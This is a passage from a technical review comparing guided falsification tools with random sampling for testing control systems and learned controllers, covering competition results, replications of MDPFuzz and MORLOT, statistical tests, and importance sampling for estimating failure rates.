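| FlexiFal | 10 of 10 | 265.0 |
| Part-X | 10 of 10 | 307.9 |
| Uniform random | 10 of 10 | 472.2 |
| ATheNA | 9 of 10 | 293.6 |
| GLLMPro | 9 of 10 | 316.7 |
| ConBO-LS | 6 of 10 | 782.2 |
| ARIsTEO | 4 of 10 | 981.8 |

ATheNA and GLLMPro each missed only one trial, which could easily be bad luck. ConBO-LS's shared budget put it at a disadvantage. ARIsTEO had no such disadvantage, and its result was similar the year before, with six successes out of ten.

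The likely cause is the mixing of units in the robustness value, which ForeSee's developers call the scale problem. With ω(t) for the engine speed and v(t) for the car's speed, a run satisfies AT6b if the engine exceeds its limit at some point or the car stays under its own, so

ρ = max( max over t in [0,30] of (ω(t) − 3000), min over t in [0,8] of (50 − v(t)) )

Engine speed varies by thousands and car speed by tens, so the engine term usually decides the result. Four invented runs show what this does to a search:

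| Run | Peak engine speed | Top car speed, first 8 seconds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,600 | 55 | 600 |
| B | 3,100 | 30 | 100 |
| C | 2,950 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2,950 | 51 | −1 |

Run A is already fast enough for a failure and only needs a lower engine speed. But the simplest way to reduce engine speed is to close the throttle, which also slows the car. A search that follows robustness will go from A to B and then to C, losing 25 units of car speed. It then has to regain that speed without pushing the engine over the limit. Each extra unit of car speed lowers the robustness by only 1, while exceeding the engine limit by 40 revolutions raises it to at least 40.

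Random sampling ignores the size of the robustness value, so the scale problem cannot mislead it.

ForeSee avoids comparing the two margins, so it has no need to rescale the signals. Its measure, QB-robustness, uses the numerical margin of one chosen part of the requirement and treats other parts as true or false. On AT6b, for example, the search could work on the car's speed and check only whether the engine stays within its limit. The best part to work on isn't obvious in advance, so ForeSee runs a tree search over the structure of the formula. This search picks a sequence of sub-formulas, and ForeSee then runs CMA-ES for up to ten generations in an attempt to falsify the last one. The result influences which sequence the tree search picks next.

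This remedy makes guidance useful again, but the gain over random sampling is modest. ForeSee needs about half as many simulations as random sampling on AT6b and AT6c and two-thirds as many on AT6a, but slightly more on AT6abc (163.2 against 149.0). CRLFal does much better, needing between a third and a ninth as many simulations as random sampling on these four requirements. Its developers attribute this kind of improvement to rewarding the agent during the run, which gives it more information than a single number at the end.

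ATheNA's developers used human knowledge to write an objective that rewarded an average throttle near 45% and light braking. On AT6b, they gave this objective more weight than robustness. The tool still needed an average of 293.6 simulations in its successful trials, perhaps because a target for average throttle doesn't specify how the throttle should change over time.

### Getting stuck on an easy requirement

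ForeSee missed the failure on AT2 in three of ten trials in both 2025 and 2026. About one random input in 19 fails in the fixed format, so a random trial of 1,500 simulations is virtually certain to find a failure. The scale problem cannot explain ForeSee's result, because AT2 involves only the engine speed.

A plausible cause is that the robustness function has many valleys. More throttle raises the engine speed, but it can also make the gearbox shift up, which lowers the engine speed. If CMA-ES narrows its distribution around an input just on the wrong side of such a shift, small changes may never reach a failure, and the rest of the budget is wasted. Random sampling cannot get stuck this way because each draw is independent of the last.

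Flat robustness causes a similar problem. The competition's pacemaker must deliver between 8 and 15 paces in ten seconds. The count presumably rises in whole steps, so most small changes to the input would leave the robustness unchanged and give a hill-climbing method no slope to follow. ForeSee never broke this requirement in ten trials, while random sampling broke it in six trials in the fixed format and eight in the free format.

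Some tools found the failure despite the flatness. ATheNA succeeded in all ten trials, after 129.7 simulations on average. Its developers had worked out that the failure requires a low target rate throughout the run, and they rewarded low rates directly. GLLMPro needed only 4.8 simulations, quite possibly because its language model could infer this requirement from the signal names.

ForeSee's worst result, on CC2, is harder to explain. CC2 requires the gap between the last two cars to reach at least 15 at some point in every 30-second window. Random sampling finds a violation after about 12 simulations in the fixed format, but ForeSee succeeded twice in 2025 and never in 2026.

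Sixty random draws at the start of each trial could prevent some of these failures of guidance, using only 4% of the budget. They have about a 95% chance of breaking AT2 and an even better chance of breaking CC2.

### The magnet controller

The levitating magnet benchmark provides the competition's best evidence on learned controllers, because random sampling has results for it in both formats. Whenever the magnet is off its target by more than a set tolerance, it must return to within that tolerance in at most two seconds and stay there for one second. The tolerance is 0.005 + β · |target|, with β = 0.03 in the main version.

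| Method | Free: trials with a failure | Free: mean simulations | Fixed: trials with a failure | Fixed: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 of 10 | 38.6 | 10 of 10 | 277.2 |
| Part-X | 10 of 10 | 15.2 | 10 of 10 | 145.8 |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10 | 72.9 | 10 of 10 | 126.6 |
| ATheNA | 10 of 10 | 198.3 | 10 of 10 | 52.9 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 of 10 | 366.9 | 10 of 10 | 75.9 |
| ARIsTEO | 3 of 10 | 25.0 | 10 of 10 | 129.2 |
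| GLLMPro | no result | no result | 10 of 10 | 158.2 |

Only Part-X beats random sampling in the free input format, but every guided tool does in the fixed format. The fixed format has three constant targets in 40 seconds, so the target changes only twice. In the free format the target can jump every three seconds, and each change is another chance for a random signal to disturb the controller. The free format also has more parameters for an optimiser to search, which may be why ATheNA and ConBO-LS need about four to five times as many simulations there as in the fixed format.

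Three of ARIsTEO's ten free-format trials found a failure quickly. Oddly, the other seven went through 1,500 simulations without finding one, although about one random input in 39 fails. The 2025 result was similar, with four quick successes. ARIsTEO fits a simple linear model to the system and searches that model for failures. If an early fit is poor, the search may keep producing inputs that fail on the linear model but pass on the real system.

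A small change to the tolerance greatly affects most of the guided tools. Raising β from 0.03 to 0.04 increases the permitted error at a target of 2 from 0.065 to 0.085. In the fixed format, this reduces the number of successes from ten to five for ForeSee, four for ARIsTEO, one for ATheNA, and none for ConBO-LS. Only GLLMPro is unaffected, with ten successes after an average of 170.1 simulations.

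Random sampling has no result at β = 0.04 in either format, so its rank there is unknown. Any input that breaks the requirement at 0.04 also breaks it at 0.03, so someone could easily get a rough estimate by checking the ten known random failures from each format against the wider tolerance. If all ten from a format passed, failures in that format would be much rarer at 0.04 than at 0.03.

On NNx, random sampling succeeded in eight of ten fixed-format trials. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ConBO-LS and Part-X succeeded in all ten, and ForeSee in none.

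These two magnet requirements are the only ones on a learned system for which the competition publishes random sampling results. It publishes none for the condenser or for five synthetic benchmarks, which Khandait and colleagues describe as built from recurrent networks. No tool found a failure in the second of those five in either year, and without a random sampling result there is no bound on how often it fails. Most of what the competition shows about random sampling therefore concerns conventional controllers.

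### Song and colleagues' learned controllers

In 2022, Song and colleagues tested many more learned controllers, using tools that are now several years old. They simulated 100 random inputs on each system, then ran four guided methods with 30 trials per controller and up to 300 simulations per trial. Two methods came from Breach (Global Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES) and two from S-TaLiRo (simulated annealing and SOAR, a stochastic optimiser that restarts when it stops making progress).

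The table shows how many of the 30 trials broke the hard safety requirement for some of these controllers. The abbreviations in brackets, such as PPO and TD3, stand for the reinforcement-learning algorithms that trained them.

| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control (SAC) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
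| Fuel control (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping (PPO) | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Parking (DDPG and TD3, each) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Condenser (DDPG, PPO and A2C, each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods fail on several AI-enabled systems and that testers need new ones. Differences between the methods support part of this conclusion. On the fuel controllers, SOAR found no failures, while Nelder-Mead found one every time. But unless someone finds a failure, the zeros for the condenser could mean either that the searches were weak or that the controllers meet their requirement. That requirement permits a pressure error of 0.5, twice what the competition's condenser allows.

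The results also omit random sampling at the same budget of 300 simulations per trial. A controller that passed all 100 random inputs could still have a failure probability of up to 0.03, in which case random sampling would find a failure in practically every trial. At a failure probability of 0.0001, it would do so in about one trial out of 30, the same rate as Nelder-Mead and annealing on the DDPG cruise control. The 100 passes are consistent with both probabilities, so the guided tools could be much better than random sampling or no better.

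Some of the results can be explained without guidance. All four guided methods made both parking controllers fail in the first simulation of every trial, and a random search would presumably have done the same. This is surprising because Song and colleagues state that they ran the guided methods only on systems that had never violated the hard safety requirement in the random simulations. Yet they also report that learned parking controllers did worse than the conventional one on this requirement in those simulations.

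Nelder-Mead's success on the fuel controllers may have had little to do with guidance either, since it needed only six or seven simulations on average. Breach's configuration in the 2019 competition tried corners before starting Nelder-Mead. If Song and colleagues used a similar configuration, corner sampling probably found these failures and would have scored 30 out of 30 on its own, while simulated annealing and SOAR scored zero.

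Comparing against random sampling with the same simulation budget would have been practical for at least some of these systems. The Nelder-Mead trials on the PPO fuel controller took about 1.4 seconds per simulation, so 30 random trials of 300 simulations each would have taken at most about three and a half hours.

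## Running a fair comparison, and replications that changed the result

Adding a random baseline is cheap, but small details of the set-up can decide which method wins. In one published comparison, a single setting in the test code cut the number of failures credited to random testing by more than 60%. A tester can avoid most such problems by working through six steps:

1. Give every method the same input space, including control points and interpolation.
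2. Run every method on the same simulator, and use the same code to decide whether a run failed.
3. Set equal budgets that include start-up samples, training data and tuning.
4. Run enough trials to tell a real difference from luck.
5. Re-check the reported failures with independent code.
6. Report every trial, including those that found nothing.

### Costs outside the budget

The 2026 competition limits each trial to 1,500 simulations, but this limit does not include the work of preparing a tool for a benchmark, which Khandait and colleagues acknowledge can take a lot of time.

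ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered the models, wrote a separate objective for each of 29 requirements, and chose how to weight each objective against robustness. On AFC27, their objective lowers one throttle point and raises its two neighbours above 40 degrees, which produces the abrupt move that triggers the requirement. An engineer needs a good understanding of the requirement and the model to write this, and the simulation count doesn't include that effort.

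For requirements AT51 and AT54, the developers gave robustness no weight. Their objectives depend only on the throttle and brake values, so a computer could find the best-scoring input without running the transmission model. The results therefore show how good the developers' idea was, but they don't show whether feedback from simulations helps.

| Requirement and format | Uniform random | ATheNA |
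|---|---|---|
| AT51, free | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| AT51, fixed | 10 of 10, mean 20.5 | 10 of 10, mean 85.9 |
| AT54, free | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AT54, fixed | 10 of 10, mean 47.9 | 10 of 10, mean 119.0 |

The idea may have helped on AT51 in the free format, but random sampling has the better figures in the other three rows.

FlexiFal's published simulation counts also leave out the simulations used for tuning. Its developers chose the size of its starting data set by trial and error, so they must have run the tool at other sizes too. On AT52 in the fixed format, the ten published trials used 750 simulations in total, almost the same as the 741 that random sampling used. If the developers had first tried data sets of 25 and 50 inputs, with ten trials of each, they would have run at least another 750 simulations, which would at least double the total.

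A fair comparison either counts the runs used to tune the guided tool's parameters or sets those parameters beforehand on other systems. It should also give the baseline the same information as the tool. If an engineer knows that AT51 tends to fail with throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50%, the random sampler can draw values near those too, so any remaining advantage of the guided tool comes from its search.

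Counting only simulations can also leave out other work that a method does. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes Synthify, which first builds a simple program that imitates the neural network with one or a few linear controllers. Synthify then uses this program to search for failures, because a network can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as a linear controller. On eight systems, it was on average 12.8 times as fast as Ψ-TaLiRo at finding a single violation.

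To compare Synthify with random sampling, a tester should measure total time, including the time Synthify takes to build its stand-in for the neural network. The tester could also run random sampling on the stand-in and confirm each failure on the real network, which would show how much of Synthify's gain comes from faster runs and how much from its search.

### Re-checking failures

Each team in the competition submits the inputs that caused failures, and the organisers rerun them. Their validator checks that each input stays within the allowed ranges, that the run breaks the requirement, and that the reported robustness is consistent with that result.

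The results of a tool called FalCAuN show why reported failures need to be checked. FalCAuN learns a simplified model of the system and searches the model for a failure. It divides time into steps, which last five seconds for the line of cars. On CC4 in the free format, FalCAuN reported a failure in all ten trials and random sampling found none, but the validator did not confirm FalCAuN's result.

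CC4 requires that, within 30 seconds after every moment up to second 65, a five-second stretch begins in which the gap between the last two cars stays at least 8. Suppose that in the first 35 seconds the gap is at least 8 only from second 12 to second 18. That stretch is long enough, so the requirement holds at the start of the run. But a tool that checks the gap only at seconds 10, 15 and 20 finds it large enough only at second 15. The tool therefore finds no five-second stretch and reports a failure that did not happen.

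Khandait and colleagues expected some disagreement of this kind. CRLFal and ForeSee each found confirmed failures of CC4 in eight of ten trials, so CC4 can fail on other inputs.

Re-checking reported failures catches false alarms but not missed failures. If the baseline's own checker overlooks a collision, nobody sends that run to the validator. A tester should therefore also re-check a sample of each method's passing runs.

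### How many trials are enough

Suppose a guided tool finds a failure in all ten of its trials and random sampling does so in seven. If the two methods were equally good, the three unsuccessful trials could be any three of the 20. The probability that all three belong to random sampling is

C(10,3) / C(20,3) = 120 / 1,140 = 0.105

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The opposite result would be just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is 0.21. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its p-value has nothing to do with the failure probability p. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

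| Trials per method | Successes of the two methods | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and 7 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 and 6 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 and 5 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 20 and 14 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 30 and 21 | 0.002 |

If two methods get ten trials each and one succeeds every time, the difference is statistically significant only if the other fails at least five times. The difference between success rates of 70% and 100% is large in practice, but establishing it takes about 20 trials per method.

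Many of the apparent wins and losses in the competition are not statistically significant under this test. In the fixed format, random sampling had a higher falsification rate than a guided tool in 14 comparisons and a lower one in 28. Only four of the 14 wins and 14 of the 28 losses have a p-value below 0.05. Eight of the 14 significant losses are on the fuel controller, where the random sampler's settings are in doubt, and the other six are on AT1 and CC4. The remaining 24 differences are too small for ten trials to show which method is better, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

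More trials help only if they are independent. On every requirement that FalCAuN falsified, its mean number of simulations equals its median (both are 474 on CC4, for example). Its ten trials were probably the same run repeated, so they provide no more information than one trial would.

### Effect sizes and survival curves

A p-value does not measure how large a difference is. With enough trials, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Tests for Assessing Randomized Algorithms*, explain how to compare methods whose results depend on chance. One of the measures they recommend is the Vargha–Delaney effect size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trial of one method does better than a randomly chosen trial of the other, with a tie counting as half:

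A = (wins + ties / 2) / (number of pairs)

Suppose a guided tool needed 5, 12, 20 and 40 simulations in four trials, and random sampling needed 10, 30, 60 and 100. Pairing each guided trial with each random one gives 16 pairs. The guided trial is quicker in 12 of them, so A is 0.75. An A of 0.5 means neither method tends to be quicker.

The A measure can include trials that use up the budget without success. Each ranks below every successful trial and ties with the others. This avoids the bias of averaging only successful trials. However, A uses only the order of the results, so a lead of five simulations counts as much as a lead of 1,000. The tester should report the simulation counts too.

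The Mann–Whitney test is the usual way to get a p-value from the same ordering. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value with three runs each is 0.1, so three runs per method can never give a significant result at the 0.05 level. With five runs each, the same outcome gives a p-value of 0.008.

A survival curve plots the share of trials that have not yet found a failure against the number of simulations, which shows more than any single number. If seven of ten trials succeed, the curve starts at 100%, drops by ten points at each success and ends at 30%. Drawing it doesn't require guessing when the other three trials would have succeeded. If a trial crashes halfway, the Kaplan–Meier method counts it up to that point and calculates later drops from the trials still running. The log-rank test can compare two whole curves.

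Random sampling has a known expected curve: the chance of no failure in n simulations is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single simulation fails. A guided tool that begins with 100 random samples should follow the same curve for those 100. If its curve drops faster only after that, the improvement comes from the search. If its curve reaches zero within the first 100, random sampling found a failure in every run and the search never started.

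### The MDPFuzz replication

MDPFuzz tests learned policies by fuzzing, which means it starts from random inputs and mutates them. Each input is the starting state of an episode. The tool keeps a pool of inputs and more often mutates the ones for which a small change makes a large difference to the policy's reward. It adds a mutated input to the pool if the reward drops or if the episode passes through unfamiliar states. A statistical model estimates how unfamiliar the states are.

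This last part, called coverage guidance, was the main new idea in MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues presented in 2022. They reported that it helped the tool find more failures on four systems in twelve-hour tests, but they did not compare the tool with random testing.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) started their replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, from the original code and found serious bugs in it. In a task where several agents must spread out without colliding, the pool held the final states of episodes instead of the starting states, so many tests began near the end of an episode. The code also included the version without coverage guidance for only one of the four systems, and that version was needlessly slowed because it still calculated coverage and then ignored the result.

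After fixing the bugs, they reran both versions three times each. The version without coverage guidance found more failures on three of the four systems, all except CARLA, a driving simulator. On those three, it ran as many tests in under six hours as the full tool ran in the whole campaign. When they left some or all of the bugs in the multi-agent task unfixed, they got a result like the original one, so those bugs had probably affected the published experiments.

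They then reimplemented the tool from its published description, and added three systems and a random baseline. Each method had 5,000 tests, and the 1,000 random inputs that initially fill the pool counted towards them. They used five random seeds per system, but only three in CARLA.

Both versions of the fuzzer found more failures than random testing on six of the seven systems. Coverage guidance again did not help. The version without it found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more in CARLA, though the CARLA figure comes from three runs, too few for statistical significance. None of the 20 combinations of settings tried for the coverage model made a clear difference.

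The replication supports the claim that guided search works better than random testing, but contradicts the claim that this tool's  supposed advantage improves its results. The original study had no random baseline, so it could not separate the two claims.

The seventh system was Lunar Lander, where a policy lands a spacecraft and the test input is the initial push, described by two numbers. All three methods found about the same number of failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb simulated four million evenly spaced inputs, and roughly 0.5% failed, the lowest rate of the seven systems. At that rate, 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures.

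The Lunar Lander tie goes against the general pattern that guidance helps most when failures are rare. It is also surprising because failures are denser in some parts of the input space, which should suit a method that mutates promising inputs. Mazouni and Gotlieb regard it as a limitation of how the fuzzers explore.

Counting failures may also favour the fuzzers on the other systems, since mutating one near miss several times can produce many almost identical failures. In CARLA and the multi-agent task, plots of the failing inputs suggest that random testing found a wider variety of them, while the fuzzers mostly found ones in a few clusters.

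### The MORLOT replication

Haq, Shin and Briand presented MORLOT, a method for testing a driving system while it drives, in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022). A reinforcement-learning agent controls the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather in CARLA. At each step it picks one of 17 small changes, such as a little more throttle or rain, to try to make the driving system break any of six requirements, which include staying in lane and not hitting the car in front. Haq, Shin and Briand reported that MORLOT outperformed both random testing and existing search methods.

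*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with random testing. It used the same driving system, three routes and four-hour budget, but ran each method 20 times per route, twice as many as in the original study.

They found a setting in the code that changes how the test detects collisions. The original package did not document this setting at first. With one value, the test uses the simulator's collision sensors. With the other, it records a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects falls to zero. This check misses most collisions because the distance comes close to zero without reaching it.

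The problem did not affect MORLOT, because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor detected a collision. But random testing relied on the distance alone by default. The table shows the average number of violations per run, over all six requirements.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
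| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the distance check, random testing recorded no collisions with the car in front on any route. With the sensors, it recorded an average of 1.5 on the straight route, 9.2 on the left turn and 0.45 on the right turn. Results with the distance check matched those of the original paper. With the sensors, MORLOT lost its lead, and there was no significant difference on any route in how many of the requirements each method broke.

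Giamattei and colleagues also worked out why MORLOT did no better than random actions. MORLOT stores what it learns in a table with one row per state, and describes a state by the exact values of 19 quantities, such as positions and speeds. The same state hardly ever occurs twice, so it can seldom use what it has learned.

MORLOT also targets whichever unbroken requirement seems closest to failing. Once it had broken the easy ones, the next target was usually the rule against hitting static objects such as traffic signs. Neither method broke that rule in any of the 20 runs on any route, so MORLOT wasted the rest of its budget on it.

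They then built a better agent, which replaces the table with a neural network (a deep Q-network, or DQN) that can treat similar states alike. The new agent tries to cause only collisions with the car in front. On the straight and right-turn routes, it caused about twice as many collisions as random testing in the same four hours. It did no better than random testing for about the first 50 minutes, while it was still exploring, and that time counted towards the four hours. On the straight route, it still caused its first collision about an hour earlier than random testing on average.

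On the left turn, the new agent did worse than random testing. All three differences are significant, with p-values between 0.002 and 0.004. The agent's reward grows as the distance between the two cars shrinks, so it learned to steer its car closer to the driving system's car, but this rarely led to a collision on this route.

Random testing did well on the left turn partly by accident. Only four of the 17 actions affect the front car's throttle or steering, and random steps to the left and right tend to cancel out, so the car mostly goes straight. It runs into an obstacle at the start of the curve and stops partly in the lane, where the driving system hits it. Averaging usually makes random inputs too mild to cause a failure, but here it kept the front car on the straight path that led to the crash.

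The revised agent is good evidence that guidance can beat random testing on a large learned driving system. But it had a redesigned learner and only one goal, and its reward was still misleading on one of three routes. A team with a new route would not know which of the two results to expect.

### Other reported leads over random testing

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that its tool, STARLA, finds more faulty episodes than random testing. STARLA uses a genetic algorithm that cuts two episodes at a point where the agent was in a similar state and joins the start of one to the end of the other. It favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions chosen with low certainty.

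Random testing finds failures in proportion to the number of episodes it runs, so it could match STARLA by running more. Whether STARLA outperforms it therefore depends on what counts towards STARLA's budget. STARLA trains its failure-prediction model on episodes recorded during the agent's training and on random runs of the finished agent, which the search reuses as its starting population.

A team that trained the agent may already have those training episodes, in which case using them takes almost no extra effort. A team testing a supplier's controller probably won't have them. STARLA also requires the agent's internal values for each possible action, which a black-box tester cannot see.

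Matteo Biagiola and Paolo Tonella's tool Indago also learns from the agent's training history. It trains a classifier to predict which starting conditions cause failures, and uses the classifier in place of the simulator during most of the search. They reported that it found 50% more failures than earlier techniques. The same question about the training data applies to Indago.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that its method reduces testing effort by more than 50% compared with random testing, without any training data. The method places each new test in the emptiest part of the input space. If the one input ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is most likely to be at or near 1, because 1 is the point furthest from its nearest earlier test. When the agent balances a pole on a cart, the tester can also direct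 the tests to high initial speeds, which make the task harder.

The method produces its list of tests without feedback from any results, so the saving comes from spreading the tests out and knowing which tasks are hard. Halving the average number of tests is a modest gain compared with the factors of hundreds or thousands that guided search can achieve when failures are very rare.

According to the same paper, feedback from rewards becomes less useful as agents improve. In the pole-balancing task, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward can't be used to tell which success came closest to failure. Yet the fuzzers in the MDPFuzz replication beat random testing on this task. This may be because they also measure how much the reward changes after a small mutation, which can identify an input close to a failure even though its own reward is perfect.

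### When the same input gives different results

Some simulators include randomness that the tester does not control. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that in CARLA, other vehicles choose a random direction at each junction, and they know of no way to control this completely. The same input may therefore cause a collision in one run but not in the next.

Suppose an input fails in 30% of runs. A validator that repeats it once will reject the failure 70% of the time, even though the driving system did crash. With five repeats, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises to 83%. So it is better to report how many repeats failed than to label the input as confirmed or unconfirmed.

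Random sampling needs little adjustment when the same input can pass in one run and fail in another. The failure probability p becomes the chance that a random input fails in a random run, and the formulas for waiting times and bounds still hold as long as the runs are independent.

Random variation between simulations causes more trouble for a guided search, because the search relies on individual results. It may abandon a dangerous input that happened to pass, or run many simulations near a harmless one that happened to score badly. Repeating each input five times and averaging the robustness cuts the random error by a little more than half, but 1,500 simulations then cover only 300 different inputs.

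The alternative is to fix the simulator's random seed so that each input gives the same result every time. This makes failures repeatable but tests fewer conditions. When Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the seed in Lunar Lander, they also fixed the shape of the ground, so the 0.5% failure rate applies to a single landscape. A team could repeat the comparison on 20 landscapes, using the same 20 for every method.

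Results can also differ between simulator versions, and the competition's participants used different versions of MATLAB and Simulink. A clear failure will probably reappear in another version, but one with a robustness of −0.0018, like those found in the steam condenser, might not. Testers should therefore publish the robustness of each failure along with the input.

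## When random sampling should be the main method

The comparisons so far score a method by how soon it finds a failure or how many it finds. But a company deciding whether to release a controller needs to know how often it will fail in use, and the engineers who repair it need to know the whole range of inputs that make it fail. Random sampling is the natural starting point for both, although it isn't enough on its own when failures are very rare.

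### How often a system fails in use

A controller's failure rate in use is its failure probability p under the operational distribution, which is the distribution of inputs it receives in service. If a tester draws a fixed number N of inputs from this distribution and the controller fails on F of them, F/N is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning it is right on average over repeated tests.

The share of tests that fail in a guided search doesn't estimate the share of all inputs that fail, because the search keeps returning to dangerous inputs. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested an automated parking system with three input parameters. On an even grid of 15,625 inputs, 3.6% failed. In one run, random sampling found 89 failures in 2,000 simulations (4.5%), while an evolutionary search called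 NSGA-II found 429 (21%). Under a stricter definition of failure, 0.4% of the grid failed, compared with 5.6% of NSGA-II's tests. NSGA-II's share was therefore about 6 times too high under the first definition and 14 times too high under the second, so no fixed correction would have worked for both.

Even the failure rate from random sampling is not the failure rate in use, because the speeds and timing of pedestrians in real car parks are not spread evenly over a range.

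### What a direct estimate costs

Drawing from the operational distribution becomes expensive when failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety on the road. They treated each mile as one draw and used the zero-failure bound, solved for the number of miles n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To rule out a death rate that high with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

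The same formula gives much smaller numbers for more frequent events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These figures apply only if no one dies during the test. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require the fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years, with about 96 deaths. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, because otherwise the early miles would have been driven by a different system.

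A simulator can cover these miles faster but needs just as many. The number of passes needed also depends on the formula. For a test without failures, Corso and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is valid but very loose when p is small. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0002 takes about 46 million passes under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 15,000 under the exact bound.

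### Importance sampling

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling when they ran risky starting positions more often and gave the resulting failures less weight. In general, the tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution q that favours dangerous inputs, instead of from the operational distribution P. Each failing input x then counts by its weight w(x):

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

estimate of p = (sum of w(x) over all failing runs) / N

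Suppose a water tank overflows in 20% of storms and never otherwise, and one in 1,000 runs in service has a storm. The true overflow rate is therefore 0.0002 per run. If a tester includes a storm in half of the test runs, each storm run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 test runs, about 500 have storms and the tank overflows in about 100. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 550,000 runs to be as precise.

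Now suppose the controller has a second weakness that the tester doesn't know about. It lets the tank overflow in 10% of runs where the inflow rises and falls quickly, and 1% of runs in service are like this. The true rate is now 0.0012. If the proposal leaves these runs out, the estimate stays near 0.0002 however many simulations the tester adds. The added simulations also narrow the interval around the estimate, which makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

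A proposal that includes such runs too rarely is hardly any safer. If one run in 10,000 has a quick rise and fall, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no failure of this kind, and the estimate is then about 0.0002 again. In the remaining 10% of tests, a single failure with a weight of 100 pushes the estimate up to about 0.1. The method is still unbiased, but a team that runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

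Corso and colleagues say that large weights are a sign of a poor proposal. In the example, about one test in ten contains a run with a weight of 100, and most of those runs pass, so a tester should inspect the weights of passing runs as well as failing ones.

One remedy is to draw some of the inputs, say a tenth, from the operational distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents the wild estimate of 0.1. But 100 operational runs would still miss the second weakness nine times out of ten.

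The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to how often each occurs in service. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but a tester can approximate it in stages. In the cross-entropy method, the tester draws a batch of runs, fits a new proposal to the worst 1 to 20% using their weights, and repeats. Guided search can also help by finding failures on which to centre the proposal.

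### Dense reinforcement learning for driving tests

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes. The proposal distribution is a neural network that controls the surrounding traffic. The other vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability the network has learned.

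Such a network is hard to train because nearly all driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. So Feng and colleagues deleted the moments when no crash was close and trained on the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. They tested this on a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause crashes, and deleted 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on everything made no progress.

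The main simulation used a two-lane highway, and each test covered 400 metres. The team counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests needed | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Crashes per test | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Crashes in that many tests | about 30 | about 290 |

The trained traffic reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 2,100. The reduction was smaller than the increase in crash frequency, which was about 20,000 times, because the crashes have unequal weights and about ten times as many are needed to reach the same precision. On a model of a real German roundabout, the number of tests fell by a factor of about 2,400. Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of between 1,000 and 100,000 times across all their experiments.

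These figures count only the evaluation tests and leave out the simulations needed to train the traffic. A team can reuse the trained traffic to test several systems, since it also worked on a second driving model without retraining, and testing was again about 1,000 times faster. The tester must be able to control the other vehicles and must know how likely each manoeuvre is in real traffic, because the weights depend on that likelihood. If the traffic model contains too little tailgating, tests with natural and trained traffic will give the same wrong crash rate.

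The team also tried a more standard training method, which learns from the traffic the network is currently producing. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the finished network underestimated the crash rate. A high number of crashes therefore doesn't prove that a proposal is good.

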